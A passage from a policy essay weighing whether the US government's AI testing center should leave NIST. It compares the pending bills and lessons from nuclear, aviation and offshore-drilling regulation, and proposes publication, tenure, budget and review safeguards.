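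The bill makes both a study of moving the center out of NIST and the publication of evaluations optional. Transformer wrote that the bill "calls for" the study, but the text says the commerce secretary "may" conduct one, so a secretary who likes the present arrangement could decline. The study would also consider only other homes within the Commerce Department. Similarly, the director "may" release evaluations.

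In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a larger plan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would move the center out of NIST to report directly to the commerce secretary, with $100 million a year for three years, more than the UK institute's roughly $80 million. The center would license private auditors to check large developers' safety plans and whether the companies followed them. It would set conflict-of-interest rules for the auditors, refer violations to the attorney general and publish periodic summaries of the findings. It could charge fees to the auditors and the largest developers.

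This draft would move the center out of NIST but keep testing and promotion together. It lists continued American leadership and faster "secure innovation and adoption" as the center's first two aims, and measuring national security risks as the fourth. The director would be responsible for helping companies spread AI, testing their models and licensing their auditors.

The sponsors later divided the draft into smaller bills. The part on the most advanced models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Under it, a new Commerce under secretary for AI security would license the auditors, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).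 If Congress passed both this bill and H.R. 9363, testing and licensing would be in different offices of the Commerce Department.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that would assign testing to a security agency, the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, and the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. A developer would generally have to act on the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

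The Federation of American Scientists wants to make private auditors independent of the companies they audit. In its 2026 paper *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to companies. An auditor that gave a developer bad news would have less reason to fear losing the next contract. But a developer that expected bad news could decline to join.

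OpenAI asked for a stronger civilian center in its June blueprint, which is compatible with most of these plans. The company's lobbyists have since backed provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to a Washington Examiner report cited by Amuse on X.

| Proposal | Who would test or audit | Main change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | The center, in NIST | A legal basis | Introduced, no committee vote reported |
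| H.R. 9363 | The center, in NIST | A legal basis and up to $20 million a year | Through committee, no House vote reported |
| Great American AI Act | The center, outside NIST, and licensed auditors | Up to $100 million a year, plus fees | Draft, since divided into smaller bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors licensed by a Commerce under secretary | Required audits, emergency orders | Introduced, under revision |
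| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Compulsory review before release | Introduced November 10 |
| Independent clearinghouse | Accredited auditors | Neutral choice of auditor | Proposal by a nonprofit |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The center | More resources and responsibilities | Proposal by a company |

None of the bills has become law. H.R. 9363 has gone furthest, with a 29–0 vote in the House Science Committee on June 25. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a floor vote in December. In November, lawmakers were trying to attach AI proposals to the year-end defence bill, another possible route, but those proposals concerned chip exports. On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance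 it without Obernolte. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### The argument for separation

Some members of the House Science Committee considered moving the center to the departments of Energy, War or State, Transformer reported, because the Commerce Department's mission of economic growth could conflict with the center's work on safety. The general argument runs as follows:

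1. A body that must promote an industry has reason to soften its findings about that industry.
2. Outsiders cannot easily detect the softening.
3. Testing should therefore sit apart from promotion.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that separation removes most of the motive to soften findings. If it doesn't, the first two premises support making softened findings easier to detect at least as strongly as they support creating a new agency. The United States has separated oversight from promotion in three other industries, with mixed results.

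### Nuclear power, 1974

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a private nuclear power industry and also keep it safe. In 1957 the AEC published a study estimating that a worst-case reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. It commissioned an update in 1964, when companies were planning much larger reactors, but did not publish the new estimates, which reached 45,000 deaths. Outsiders saw the documents only in 1973, after critics of nuclear power had threatened to sue.

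This episode supports the first two premises. The AEC had a motive to withhold the estimates because it was trying to persuade towns and utilities to accept reactors, and it withheld them for about eight years. Its scientists had not falsified anything. The agency softened the findings by staying silent about them, which is also what critics of the US center worry about most.

Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development. Many of the AEC's safety staff moved to the NRC. Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced how the NRC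 regulated.

The habit persisted decades later. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The NRC let the owner wait until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, but it worked closely with a company that stood to lose money.

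### Aviation, 1996

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty from 1958 to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people, and critics accused the FAA of being too easy on the fast-growing low-cost airline. That October, Congress removed the duty to promote aviation from the FAA's mandate.

This was a much smaller change than the one in 1974. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text wrote that they wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict and did not intend to alter the FAA's organization or functions. The FAA's staff, offices and leadership stayed where they were. Federal law still requires its administrator to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

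Deaths on American airlines fell to very low levels over the next two decades, though better equipment and the sharing of safety data probably explain far more of the decline than the deleted word does. Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's investigators found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. Boeing employees, acting on the FAA's behalf, had done much of the certification work.

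The 737 MAX case is directly relevant to the US center because the center depends on developers for access and information. That dependence would continue even if Congress removed every mention of competitiveness from the center's tasks. The proposed private auditors would also depend on developers, since they would need the same access.

### Offshore drilling, 2010

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs. More drilling brought the government more money. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that employees who handled oil revenue had accepted gifts from the companies they dealt with. Another inspector general's report described a safety inspector in Louisiana who checked a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company. The inspector's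 motive was personal and had little to do with the agency's mandate, so a separate safety agency could have had the same problem.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the Minerals Management Service broken up, without waiting for Congress. By October 2011 one bureau handled leasing, another safety, and a third office collected revenue, though all three still answered to the interior secretary.

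The reorganization took longer than the order suggested. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau was still using investigation policies from before the disaster. In 2019 the Interior Department relaxed some of the well-safety rules it had adopted in 2016. American waters have not had another blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, but such disasters are so rare that a decade and a half without one is weak evidence for the new structure.

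The nuclear and drilling cases strongly support the first premise, and all three cases show that outsiders can miss softened oversight for a long time. The unstated premise has weaker support, because regulators without a promotional duty still gave way to companies. They depended on the companies for information, worried about the consequences of a strict decision or hoped to work for the companies. Separation may still have helped, since nobody knows how the agencies would have behaved if they had not been divided. The cases are also a biased sample, because agencies that combine the two duties without a scandal attract few investigations.

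### What separation could cost

Defenders of the present arrangement reply first that developers share their models because NIST is not a regulator. That is a good argument against giving the center enforcement powers, but a separate center need not have any. The UK institute is outside any measurement agency and has had deeper access than most testers. Both H.R. 9363 and the Great American AI Act draft would bar any government in the United States from using what a company shares with the center to regulate that company. That protection could still apply if the center moved. Obernolte and Trahan's draft makes it less certain, however, by having the center refer problems from audits to the attorney general. A developer's lawyers would want to know when information shared in confidence could be used as evidence.

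The second reply, that testing and measurement need the same experts, is harder to answer because the center is so small. If an independent agency needed $5 million a year for managers, lawyers and secure offices, that would be half of the center's present appropriation, a quarter of the sum in H.R. 9363 and a twentieth of the sum in the draft. At the present budget, separation could easily reduce testing. With the draft's $100 million, the overhead would matter much less, and the center could lend staff to NIST when NIST needed help with a guideline.

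The National Transportation Safety Board suggests that a small separate agency can influence officials, though others fear they would ignore one. The board has about 400 employees and cannot write or enforce safety rules. Congress took it out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could criticize that department freely. It publishes its accident reports, and by its own count, regulators and companies adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. But it has a legal right to evidence, and it usually issues its findings after a well-publicized crash. An AI tester would find it harder to get attention if it relied on voluntary access and warned of accidents that hadn't happened. Obernolte's H.R. 9363 would give the center's director a seat in White House discussions of AI policy and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council, neither of which requires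 the center to leave NIST.

Moving the center to a security agency would, in principle, solve the problem of influence. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. The NSA has many cleared staff, and his bill would require developers to give it access. But a security agency would probably publish even less than the center does, so the second premise would apply more strongly. The Department of Energy is an awkward alternative. It has the national laboratories and nuclear expertise, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and inherited the AEC's promotional role.

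### Remedies short of separation

A fixed publication rule would address the second premise. Congress could require the center to publish a short summary within, say, 60 days of the release of any model it had tested. The summary would give the overall result and enough detail to judge it. The center could withhold dangerous information, but it would have to say that it had done so and give the general reason. The public would then notice if a report was missing, whereas under the AEC's arrangement it had no date on which to expect the second accident study.

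H.R. 9363 would need two changes to make this work. It would have to require the director to publish results, which the current draft leaves optional, and specify whether a company can block their publication. As drafted, the center may not publish information that a company has provided unless the company consents, and it is unclear whether this covers a score the center produced by testing the company's unreleased model.

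The rule might lead developers to stop cooperating. Congress could reduce that risk by applying the rule only to models already on the market, which the center can test as an ordinary customer, and by giving companies a few weeks to fix serious flaws first. The risk seems tolerable because the UK institute has published unflattering results about American models and usually kept its access.

A director who was harder to dismiss would have less to fear from publishing an unwelcome result. Under H.R. 9363, the commerce secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no limit on dismissal. The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon recommended that the head of offshore safety serve a fixed term long enough to span administrations. A five-year term might have discouraged the White House from removing Collin Burns from the center after four days.

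The courts may not allow strong protection against dismissal. Garcia and Siegel Singh, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, argue that the Supreme Court has weakened independent agencies, citing *Slaughter*, a case about the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. A director who only runs tests, issues no rules and answers to a cabinet secretary has a better claim to protection than a commissioner who regulates businesses, but a judge might still side with the president. As a fallback, Congress could require the White House to explain a dismissal to both chambers 30 days in advance, which wouldn't prevent the dismissal but would keep it from happening quietly.

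Separate budgets would stop the center from spending money meant for one duty on another. Congress could divide the $20 million in H.R. 9363 into $15 million for testing and $5 million for standards and international comparisons. A secretary who wanted more reports on Chinese competition would then have to ask for more money. This would protect the amount of testing better than its honesty, because the same officials would still supervise both teams. Fees would give the center some independence from Congress, and the Great American AI Act draft would cap them at the center's costs. But depending on fees from a handful of developers would give the center a new reason to keep them happy, unless the law made payment compulsory.

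Outside reviewers could catch methodological problems that a published summary would not show. Obernolte's H.R. 9363 relies on NIST's internal review procedures, so colleagues of the people who ran a test would judge its methods. The GAO could review them instead, with scientists from universities and national laboratories who hold security clearances. Under the FRONTIER Act, the GAO would already examine the market for private auditors every year.

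Reviewers could check a random sample of the center's evaluations instead of repeating them all. Suppose the center completed 40 evaluations and softened the results of four. Reviewers who checked five and could recognize a softened result would have about a 43% chance of finding at least one. Checking ten would raise the chance to about 70%. Officials who knew their work might be checked would probably soften fewer results. Reviewers could also compare the tests the center planned with those it carried out, which would help them notice any it had dropped. They would have more trouble noticing a test that nobody proposed because everyone in the office knew the result would be unwelcome.
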